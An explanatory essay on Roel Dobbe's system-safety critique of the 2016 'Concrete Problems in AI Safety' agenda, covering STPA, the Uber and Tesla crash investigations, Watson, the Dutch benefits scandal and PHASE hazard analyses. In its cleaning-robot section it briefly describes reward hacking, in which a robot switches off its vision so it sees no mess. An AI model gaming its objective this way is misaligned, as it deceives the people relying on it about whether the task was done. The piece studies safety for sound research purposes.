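# Roel Dobbe's system safety approach to AI and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited"

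## The 2016 research agenda and the engineering tradition Dobbe set against it

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence causes harm and how to prevent it, but they disagree about what the word "safe" describes. Many look for safety in an AI model's objective, its training data, and its behaviour on inputs unlike that data. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, holds that nobody can establish safety by examining the model alone. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that arises only when the parts of a system interact. An AI model in use is part of a sociotechnical system, which includes the technology, the people who use it or are affected by it, and the institutions that govern it.

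The disagreement determines who has to work on safety. If safety depends on the model, the work falls mainly to machine-learning researchers, but if it depends on the wider system, managers, operators and regulators share the work, and a better model may not reduce the danger. Dobbe's main example of the model-centred view is a research agenda from 2016. His alternative comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that finds and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations.

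### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Public discussion of AI accidents had until then focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought this made the debate needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once.

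"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two definitions of an accident. The narrower one is unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective function (the formula for the score that training tries to maximise), are careless about the learning process, or make other errors in implementing machine learning. The broader one is any case in which a designer had a task in mind and the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. Under both definitions, whether a harm is an accident depends on the designer's intention, so a harm that the designer foresaw and accepted does not count.

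Amodei and colleagues then sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrate each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the designer writes the wrong objective, the result can be negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Another possible result is reward hacking, in which the robot scores well without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded for an office free of mess may switch off its vision so that it doesn't see any.

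A designer who knows the right objective may still find it impractical to check often whether a system is meeting it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this problem scalable oversight. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor.

A system with a correct objective can still cause harm if it learned from too few or badly chosen examples. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system try new actions without disaster. For example, a robot experimenting with mopping techniques should never push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift is the problem of making a system behave safely in conditions that differ from those in training. Habits that worked for the robot in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

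Most of the proposed remedies apply to the same part of the system as the problems. To curb side effects, for instance, a designer might reduce the robot's reward whenever it changes its surroundings. The crudest version penalises the distance d(s₁, s₀) between the present state of the office, s₁, and its starting state, s₀. A robot trained this way would also resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the future that follows from the robot's actions with the future that would follow if it stayed passive. But passivity can also be dangerous, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, so they offer a third baseline, a routine already known to be safe. All three versions change the reward but leave the office, the supervision of the robot and the rules about where it may go unchanged.

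In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe complains that work of this kind concentrates on the mathematical formulation of a system and does not deal fully with its use in practice. This describes the five problems accurately, but it is too strong as a criticism of Amodei and colleagues, who chose this limit openly. They endorse research on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and leave it to others. Scope is a weaker excuse for their claim that systems which merely give recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", in contrast to systems that control machinery directly. An engineer who counts the users as part of the system has no reason to accept this, because a person who acts on a bad recommendation can do as much damage as a machine.

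### Why software weakened the search for broken parts

Nancy Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) traces system safety to the 1950s, when engineers in American aerospace and defence developed it for the most dangerous systems then being built. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has worked in safety engineering for about forty years and helped write the accident reports on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the space shuttle Columbia. She extended system safety to deal with software, greater complexity and the changing role of human operators.

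The older techniques look for components that might fail. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, describes one of the most popular, the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories devised in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could produce it. In Bell's example, a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve fails to lift (A) and at least one of three other parts also fails: the temperature device (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D). With a failure probability for each part, and on the assumption that the failures are independent, the risk follows by arithmetic:

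P(burst) = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B))(1 − P(C))(1 − P(D))]

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the assumptions behind such reasoning. Each component must work independently and behave the same way alone as it does in the whole, feedback loops must not matter, and the analyst must be able to study interactions pair by pair. These assumptions were close enough to true for electromechanical machines, but they fit software badly. Records of corroded valves help an engineer predict when the next one will fail, but software does not wear out. If a program does something dangerous, it was capable of doing so from the first day. Thomas attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, meaning that the program followed its specification but the specification was wrong.

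Machine learning complicates this contrast a little. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the details of a model's behaviour, and testers can measure how often the model errs. But an error rate measured on one set of inputs may not hold for another, a problem the 2016 agenda lists as distributional shift.

Parts can also meet their specifications and still cause problems in combination. Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device brought car ferries in Washington State to a standstill. A local rental company had installed the device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered it, and although nothing had broken, nobody could drive the rental cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived. Component reliability, which is how consistently a part does what it was specified to do, therefore differs from safety.

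### Losses, hazards and control

System safety starts from the losses to avoid. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, and Leveson and Thomas allow it to be of any kind, including a death or a leak of sensitive information. A wrongful accusation could also count. Whether an outcome is a loss does not depend on the designer's intention, which is central to the 2016 definition of an accident.

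However, the handbook allows management, regulators or customers to draw up the list, and they may not speak for the people the system affects. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, add that engineers have traditionally applied the method where everyone agreed on what was unsafe, such as an aeroplane crashing. People disagree about what counts as harm from AI, and a formal analysis cannot settle that disagreement.

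A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case outside conditions. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state even when the wind is blowing away from the city. The definition covers only what engineers can control, and they can control the release but not the wind. Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint, a rule on design or behaviour that keeps the system out of the hazardous state. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is a minimum distance between them.

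The 2016 agenda comes close to this idea in one example. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. A bucket of water in that room is a hazard in Leveson's sense. They would use the robot's reward to discourage it from carrying the bucket in, whereas a system safety engineer could also lock the door to the room.

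The control structure is the hierarchy of controllers, from software up to regulators, that enforces the constraints. Commands go down the hierarchy and feedback comes back up. For example, air traffic control instructs a flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the brakes and flaps. An arrow in a diagram of the control structure means only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that whoever receives a command will obey it.

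Every controller, whether a person or a program, works from a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. Accidents often follow when that model is wrong. In Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent and set off false signals in the sensors meant to detect touchdown. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors would produce these false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

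Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), generalises from cases like this one. It attributes accidents to inadequate control rather than to chains of failures. Broken parts still count as causes, because a system that cannot cope with a broken part is inadequately controlled. STAMP also includes causes that a search for broken parts tends to miss: mistaken requirements, absent feedback, controllers that issue conflicting commands, and management pressure.

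### STPA, worked through on a train door

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas built on STAMP. Their handbook divides it into four steps. Thomas's 2012 report groups the work differently and uses the automatic doors of a train as an example, which is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

The analyst first defines the losses, the hazards and the system's boundary. Thomas wants to prevent three losses: a passenger falls out of the train, a closing door strikes someone, or people cannot get out in an emergency. The hazards are that the doors close on a person in the doorway, open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or keep people inside during an emergency. The boundary should include whatever the designers can influence, which here means the doors and their controller but not a passenger's decision to run for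 the train.

The next step is the control diagram, in which a controller commands the doors to open and close and receives feedback on the state of the doors and the doorway. A fuller diagram would place the train's crew above the controller, and the railway company and its regulator above the crew.

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas maintain that a command can go wrong in only four ways. The table gives one entry of each kind for both commands, from Thomas's analysis.

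| How the command goes wrong | Command to open | Command to close |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Doors stay shut during an evacuation | Doors stay open as the train sets off |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | Doors open while the train is moving | Doors close on a person in the doorway |
| The timing or order is wrong | Doors open late in an emergency | Doors close before passengers have finished boarding |
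| The command stops too soon | Doors open only partly in an emergency | Doors do not close completely |

The table omits doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop, because they injure nobody. Thomas remarks that they would become hazardous if the analysis counted inconvenience as a loss, so the table's contents depend on which losses are listed at the start. Each entry in the table then becomes a requirement. For example, the train must be unable to start with a door open.

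The fourth and last step identifies loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to an unsafe action. For example, the doors might close on a passenger because the controller's process model wrongly shows the doorway as clear. A sensor may have failed, its signal may have arrived late or corrupted, or the designers may have left out a signal that the controller needed. An analyst who looks only for broken parts will find the failed sensor but can easily overlook the missing signal. This step also covers cases in which the controller gives the right command but the doors do not carry it out.

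It is harder to say how far STPA outperforms the older techniques. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that traditional analyses found, and many more, at much lower cost, but their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. STPA also doesn't estimate the probability of an accident. An engineer with money for only one of two safeguards can rank them by the severity of the losses they prevent, but she can't use STPA to determine which loss is more likely. Thomas defends the omission by arguing that a probability that some requirement is flawed expresses only the engineer's ignorance, and that she would do better to find out whether it is flawed. A decision theorist would reply that probabilities are meant to express ignorance, and that some decisions have to be made before she can find out.

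The method remains in use. Thomas (2025) still teaches the same four steps in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, and the publications MIT lists include an STPA of health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

### How Dobbe and Raji came to the subject

Dobbe trained as a control engineer, so he was familiar with feedback loops and process models. According to his CPDP conference biography, *Roel Dobbe*, he earned a doctorate in control and intelligent systems from Berkeley in 2018, then joined the first group of postdoctoral researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had published on auditing AI products for bias, worked with him there on the paper that compared the 2016 agenda with real accidents.

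Raji and Dobbe (2023) first presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* in 2020, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, more than two years before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots familiar to the public. The paper is dated 2023 because they posted it on the preprint server arXiv in December of that year. Dobbe's chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which draws seven lessons from Leveson's work, followed in 2022. General-purpose AI, meaning models built for many uses without one context of use fixed in advance, became his main target only in a policy brief of 5 February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris. In that brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

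## What Raji and Dobbe found when they compared the agenda with real accidents

Raji and Dobbe wanted to know whether the vocabulary of AI safety research describes what goes wrong when people use AI systems. They took three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda (safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight), found real cases that matched each definition, and asked what the definition left out. They did not examine reward hacking or distributional shift, and they presented their short paper as an initial investigation.

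### The crash in Tempe

Raji and Dobbe extend the idea of safe exploration to companies that develop self-driving software on public roads. Uber hired test drivers to log thousands of miles, and Tesla collected data from cars it had already sold. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies put other road users at risk from an unfinished product that is expected to fail. They therefore ask why nothing prevented the software's failure from killing someone, rather than why the software failed.

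On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

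| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other" and vehicle, by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted the same |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
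| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software detected her early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, although the company trained its human operators to watch for that.

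Uber's engineers had made the software delay emergency braking for one second because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They also capped its braking at 7 m/s², although police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If braking within the cap could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

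Uber's software switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed of impact to under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

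That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat.

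Raji and Dobbe consider whether this was a case of the "absent supervisor", a problem that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) set out for simulated learning agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They decide it was not, because Uber had the means to supervise its operators and neglected to use them. They are right about the neglect, but wrong to state that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

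The mistake is understandable, because Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, opened the board's meeting by calling the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as reported in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The NTSB's ranking of the causes is also open to dispute. A critique on the website Visual Expert calls it surprising, because the agency accepted the evidence that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation but still put the operator's lapse first. Raji and Dobbe, however, present their own view of the crash as the NTSB's instead of arguing against the NTSB's conclusion.

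### The crash in Williston

The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and at a set speed. The car passed under the trailer, and the Tesla driver died. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

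Raji and Dobbe note that press coverage focused on the car's failure to tell the white side of the truck from the sky. But the NTSB found that Tesla had not even designed the system to identify traffic crossing the car's path. The US road safety regulator also investigated and found no defect. None of the manufacturers it asked said that their emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic, at least in models up to 2016. The system therefore met its specification, which did not cover a truck turning across the road.

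Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times, and each time the driver could continue by touching the wheel. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to roads with entry and exit ramps, but the car let him use it on roads without them.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed the Tesla driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Raji and Dobbe discuss the overreliance but leave out the truck driver. Dobbe corrects this in his 2022 chapter by mentioning both drivers' errors. Raji and Dobbe also describe the Tesla driver as "bewildered and terrified", but investigators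 found no sign that he knew a crash was coming.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was people's lack of engagement with a safety feature, not how the feature worked. The NTSB's findings don't support such a clear division. Tesla's car measured the driver's attention by the force of his hands on the wheel, which the NTSB called a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised both the limits on emergency braking and the decision to switch off Volvo's system. These are technical faults in designs that the companies chose.

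### Whether the crashes count against the 2016 agenda

Amodei and colleagues use "unsafe exploration" to mean unsafe trial actions by a learning agent. Neither crash is an example of this, since nothing in the NTSB's reports suggests that either car was trying out actions to learn from them. Raji and Dobbe extend the term to cover any risk taken while a company gathers data or tests a product.

Distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe left out, would have been a closer match. Under that heading, Amodei and colleagues warn that a safety check that relies on a trained model may fail silently on unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a vision system that judges whether a route is clear. They also want systems to recognise when they are performing badly, and the software's reclassification of the same object several times in four seconds was some reason to slow the car. But better recognition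 of unfamiliar inputs would not have restored the second operator.

The crashes are still the strongest evidence in the paper, because they fall within the agenda's subject. Yet none of its five problems covers Uber's decision to test with one operator or Tesla's decision to leave Autopilot available on roads its manual ruled out.

The agenda also doesn't discuss how to stop a company from disabling a safeguard, though it explains why a designer would want one. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a fixed collision-avoidance routine that overrides the learned behaviour near the ground. They think such routines work well when designers can list the dangers in advance. Uber's test car had such a routine, the Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had turned it off.

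Another difficulty is that the 2016 definition of an accident requires the harmful result to be unexpected. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote that the death in Tempe was not an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". Raji and Dobbe similarly write that the public should expect cars under test to fail. If they are right, the definition, read strictly, excludes one of the best-known deaths involving an AI system.

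### Side effects on people outside the design

Under negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss harms that a company may know about and accept. Their main case is the Netflix Prize, a contest in which Netflix published its subscribers' film ratings, without names, so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Researchers showed that the data could still identify people. Subscribers sued, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. US law protects video records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest otherwise. They point out that worries about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, had not changed companies' decisions much.

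They also point to harms that arise before a model makes any decision. Developers of face recognition collect millions of faces, often without consent, to train and test their models. Poorly paid workers label the data, some of which is disturbing, and the computing adds to climate change. Training an agent to leave vases alone doesn't prevent these harms, because they come from building the agent.

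Amodei and colleagues do consider other people's interests. They describe side effects as a proxy for their real concern, negative externalities, which are harms to others. However, they focus on harms caused by an agent's actions, and they assume the designer wants to avoid them. In the Netflix case, the company exposed its subscribers by publishing a dataset, and the recommendation model played no part.

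These cases show what the agenda doesn't cover, but they don't refute it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly left privacy, fairness and policy to other researchers, and said that such work "has both urgency and great promise". A critic can object to drawing the line there, since people whose faces or Netflix ratings end up in a dataset may not care whether a researcher classifies their complaint as safety or privacy. But that objection is about how researchers divide up the work, and it doesn't show that anything in the agenda is false.

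### Watson at MD Anderson

Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too many resources to check often. Raji and Dobbe's example is the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool for recommending cancer treatments based on IBM's Watson system. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Raji and Dobbe report that privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on official guidelines and published studies. This made its advice too general for many patients and slow to change. In 2018, the US drug regulator approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

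Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down as a result, but the dates contradict this. The article they cite on MD Anderson's break with Watson is from 2017, the year before the drug was approved. They also cite a University of Texas review for the claim that the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard", but its title describes it as a review of procurement procedures, which makes it an unlikely source for a judgement on the quality of medical advice.

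This case fits its 2016 category better than any of the others. Amodei and colleagues expected designers to replace a measure of success that is hard to obtain with easier proxies, and they proposed that systems learn when a proxy can be trusted. Guidelines that stand in for the experience of real patients are such a proxy. But Watson hardly counts as an accident. By Raji and Dobbe's own account, no doctor was confident enough in the tool to use it on actual patients, so it is better described as an expensive project that failed before it could hurt anyone.

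Raji and Dobbe's most useful suggestion here is that a hospital can decline to use machine learning for tasks it suits badly. They contrast the cancer adviser with Watson's work on genomics, which they call the most successful Watson product and where the data are structured and consistently recorded. The 2016 agenda covers how to make a system behave well once someone has decided to build it, so it is little help to a hospital that is still deciding.

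### Three themes and what a few cases can prove

Raji and Dobbe draw three themes from the cases. First, they want safety researchers to study errors in engineering practice, from specification and testing to maintenance, as well as flaws in theory. Second, they want researchers to validate safety problems inductively, by building them up from real cases and continuing to check them. Third, they want people affected by a system to help set its safety requirements and have a meaningful way to dissent, so that a small group of developers does not decide alone.

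The NTSB's full report on Tempe gives better evidence for the theme of engineering practice than the paper does. Raji and Dobbe don't mention the one-second delay, the discarded tracking history or the disabled Volvo brakes, all of which are practical engineering decisions of the kind they have in mind. Uber changed all three after the crash. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, so its changes covered both the software and the organisation.

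Raji and Dobbe's method is less inductive than the theme of validation requires. They started from the agenda's categories and looked for cases that fit, whereas an inductive study would start from a collection of accidents and count how many the categories explain. A few chosen cases can disprove a universal claim, such as the claim that technical faults explain every AI accident, but Amodei and colleagues never made that claim. Such cases cannot show how common a type of cause is. Raji and Dobbe nevertheless conclude that reports "hardly ever" attribute these failures to a technological malfunction, and Dobbe later cites the paper in his chapter as showing that a focus on technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents. That is correct for Tempe and Williston, but the paper covers too few cases to show whether it is true of AI accidents in general.

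Raji and Dobbe could reply that a narrow scope does harm if researchers mistake it for the whole of safety. Amodei and colleagues note that people often call preventing accidents "AI safety", and they use that broad name in their title. A company that had solved all five problems might then think its product safe and test it with only one operator, who could get bored and stop watching, and with emergency braking turned off.

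It is harder to establish whether researchers made this mistake. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called the agenda one of the most important pieces on the subject, but recommended it as an introduction to "some of the problems". Two of the agenda's six authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, later helped write a new list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which includes "Systemic Safety", or reducing the hazards of deployment. This suggests that the original list had a gap and that both were willing to fill it, although they still described the new list as one of technical problems.

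## Dobbe's seven lessons and how they are applied to an AI system

Raji and Dobbe criticised the 2016 agenda without offering a method of their own. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe takes a method from *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook in which Leveson draws seven lessons from recurring mistakes in systems run by software. Dobbe pairs each lesson with a practice for AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe recommends for AI |
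|---|---|
| 1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the source of the data and the use of the output |
| 2. Chains of events cannot adequately explain accidents | Set constraints on people, organisations and technology, and decide who enforces each one |
| 3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what each controller must aim for, do, observe and know |
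| 4. Operators' errors are a product of their environment | Keep the designers', operators' and affected people's pictures of the system in line with one another |
| 5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software, and the suppliers it depends on, in an STPA |
| 6. Systems drift towards higher risk | Watch for drift through audits, accident investigations and reporting systems |
| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a "just culture", in which staff can report problems without fear |

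### Reliability and safety

The first lesson is that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and Dobbe illustrates both claims in his 2025 policy brief. Hostile actors can use an accurate face recognition system to single out members of a group, and greater accuracy makes the system better at this. AI weather forecasts used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so a bad forecast usually leads to financial losses rather than deaths.

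One example is enough to refute a universal claim, so both examples succeed in that limited sense. But aviation can tolerate a poor forecast only because its measurements and pilots are dependable, so other parts of the system must be reliable instead. Dobbe writes that in a properly designed system "safety may be guaranteed", which is too strong, since pilots and instruments also fail. When there is no safeguard between a model's output and the person it affects, the model's errors lead directly to harm.

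The face recognition example depends on who defines the losses. A government that wanted to persecute a minority would not list persecution as a loss, and could find the system safe in its own analysis.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter uses predictive policing as an example. A model predicts where crime will occur, and officers decide how to act on the predictions. If they already police some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next model. This bias requires no malice. Developers can adjust the model's output to satisfy a mathematical measure of fairness, but the bias returns through the officers' decisions and the arrest records. Dobbe would therefore include the police work, as well as the model, within the system's boundary.

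### Operators, drift and blame

Several of the lessons concern the people around the model. Regulators often ask for a human to oversee an AI system. Dobbe warns that the overseer can end up approving the system's decisions without scrutiny, and take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. He would change the operator's surroundings instead, using three of Leveson's design principles. Operators should be able to reach a safe state in more than one way, act in small steps with feedback, and see and reverse a mistake before it does harm.

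Dobbe takes the idea of drift from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that safeguards tend to weaken when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. Because this is predictable, an organisation can watch for it, but only if its staff are willing to report problems. Dobbe's advice on blame is therefore that an organisation should settle in advance how it will judge a mistake, who takes part in the judgement, and who chooses those people.

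Dobbe's example is Boeing, a company in an industry known for its safety culture. Under competitive pressure, Boeing bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed. The software involved, MCAS, was a flight-control function that pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading, though Dobbe blames a "calibration algorithm" and mentions the autopilot. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so the case illustrates the lesson about reliable software as well as the one about culture.

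### Four conditions for control, and the childcare benefits scandal

Dobbe treats an AI system as a controller, either alone or together with a person. A controller must meet four conditions:

- Goal: it has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
- Action: it can affect the state of the thing it controls.
- Observability: it can find out that state through feedback and measurement.
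- Model: it contains a model of the thing it controls. A human controller also needs a picture of how the AI behaves.

Dobbe calls all four a process model, although Leveson uses the term only for the last. When that model is wrong, the controller's command can be unsafe, missing, badly timed or of the wrong duration, the same four errors as in the train-door example.

He tests the conditions on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and Dobbe also mentions forced divorces and suicides. He puts the number of families at more than 26,000, which was an early count. The government has since recognised more parents as victims.

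Dobbe's account conflates two systems. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal instrument that Dutch authorities used to build risk profiles for detecting fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI and its legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The childcare scandal involved a different system, the tax authority's own risk classification, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised later that year. The court therefore made no finding about childcare benefits when it ruled on SyRI, and what happened to the families can't be used as evidence about SyRI.

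The tax authority's system met the action condition, since its classifications influenced decisions about families. According to Dobbe, it failed the other three: it relied on illegitimate inputs (observability), did not represent how a false accusation affects a household (model), and had no safeguards against false accusations (goal). He says the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The regulator's report he cites concerns applicants' nationality, which is related to ethnicity but not the same.

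Dobbe discusses only one control error, the wrongful classification itself. An official might also fail to withdraw a mistaken demand, collect the money before hearing the family's objection, or go on collecting after the mistake is discovered. Each error suggests a constraint, such as a ban on collecting disputed debts until someone has heard the objection. Dobbe proposes a similar remedy, proper legal protection for families who dispute a decision.

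The case supports his claim that a better model would not have been enough. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small paperwork errors, so even a family that the system had correctly flagged for such an error could be ruined. It is less clear that a hazard analysis would have prevented the scandal. Dobbe thinks analysts would "naturally" have identified the hazards if they had included the human consequences in their model, but an agency that regarded these families as likely fraudsters might have left those consequences out.

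### PHASE in three cases

Rismani and colleagues, including Dobbe, applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They divided each system into three parts, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, and drew a control diagram for each part.

| Case | Type of AI | Whom the analysts consulted | Examples of unsafe actions |
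|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warnings for premature babies, the Netherlands | Linear regression | A developer and a data scientist | Choosing unsuitable clinical data; late alarms |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes, Canada | Reinforcement learning | Two reinforcement learning researchers, over several months | Setting too large a dose; prescribing the device to an unsuitable patient |
| Image generation for storyboards | Text-to-image models | Eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and 15 artists | Setting a safety filter badly; sending safety requirements too late |

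Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that doctors easily confuse with other conditions in newborns. The model is meant to estimate a baby's risk before doctors suspect the infection. In the analysis of this example, the main loss is a baby's death or injury, and one hazard is that a doctor diagnoses the infection too late.

The analysts drew two control diagrams for the ward. If doctors are free to ignore the warning system, it provides feedback and the doctor is the highest controller. If the hospital requires doctors to use it, the system sits above them and constrains what they do. The software is the same in both diagrams, so an analyst who looked only at the model would miss the difference.

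The unsafe control actions include failing to raise an alarm and raising too many. Raising too many leads to a loss scenario in which doctors get used to false alarms, start to ignore the alarm or switch it off, and then miss a baby who is ill. An accuracy test can measure how often the alarm is wrong, but not when doctors will stop responding to it.

The next step should be a safety requirement, but the PHASE guideline does not cover these, and the sepsis case ends with its loss scenarios. A plausible requirement would be for the hospital to limit false alarms to a number that staff can follow up, and to check regularly that staff still respond. Rismani and colleagues report that the image case produced safety requirements, but their summary does not list them. Their discussion suggests that someone may need to approve the quality of the training data, because feedback is missing between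 data scientists and a responsible-AI analyst.

The analysis of the sepsis data found another hazard. Hospital records can contain signs of a doctor's suspicion, such as an order for a test. A model that learns from these signs may look accurate but warn doctors only of what they already suspect. The finding is useful, but machine-learning researchers already know this problem as label leakage and can look for it without STPA.

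The insulin case shows a limit to the lesson about reliability, because the device's safety depends heavily on the reliability of its glucose monitor, pump and algorithm. The algorithm sets doses without human approval, and the 17 unsafe actions the analysts found in the device's operation mostly concern too much or too little insulin. None relates directly to social or ethical risks. Looking beyond the reliability of components helps more at the design stage, where the analysts noticed that the simulated patients used in training might leave out under-represented groups.

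Rismani and colleagues also add a type of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards. Retraining, an update or a new use can make old assumptions false, even if nothing has broken. Leveson's lesson about drift already covers changes in how people use a system, but here the component itself may change too. The idea is plausible, but the case summaries offer only weak examples. The closest is a team that reuses old filter settings, possibly tuned for another purpose, in a new image product.

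### Studies of Dutch public services

Dobbe and his colleagues have also applied system safety to machine learning in Dutch government. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed public-sector professionals about the risks of machine learning and compared their answers with the risk factors that systems theory predicts. The professionals did not mention several of these factors, including explicit safety goals, control structures and drift towards higher risk. This gap does not show that the theory is right, because the study used the theory as its standard for comparison.

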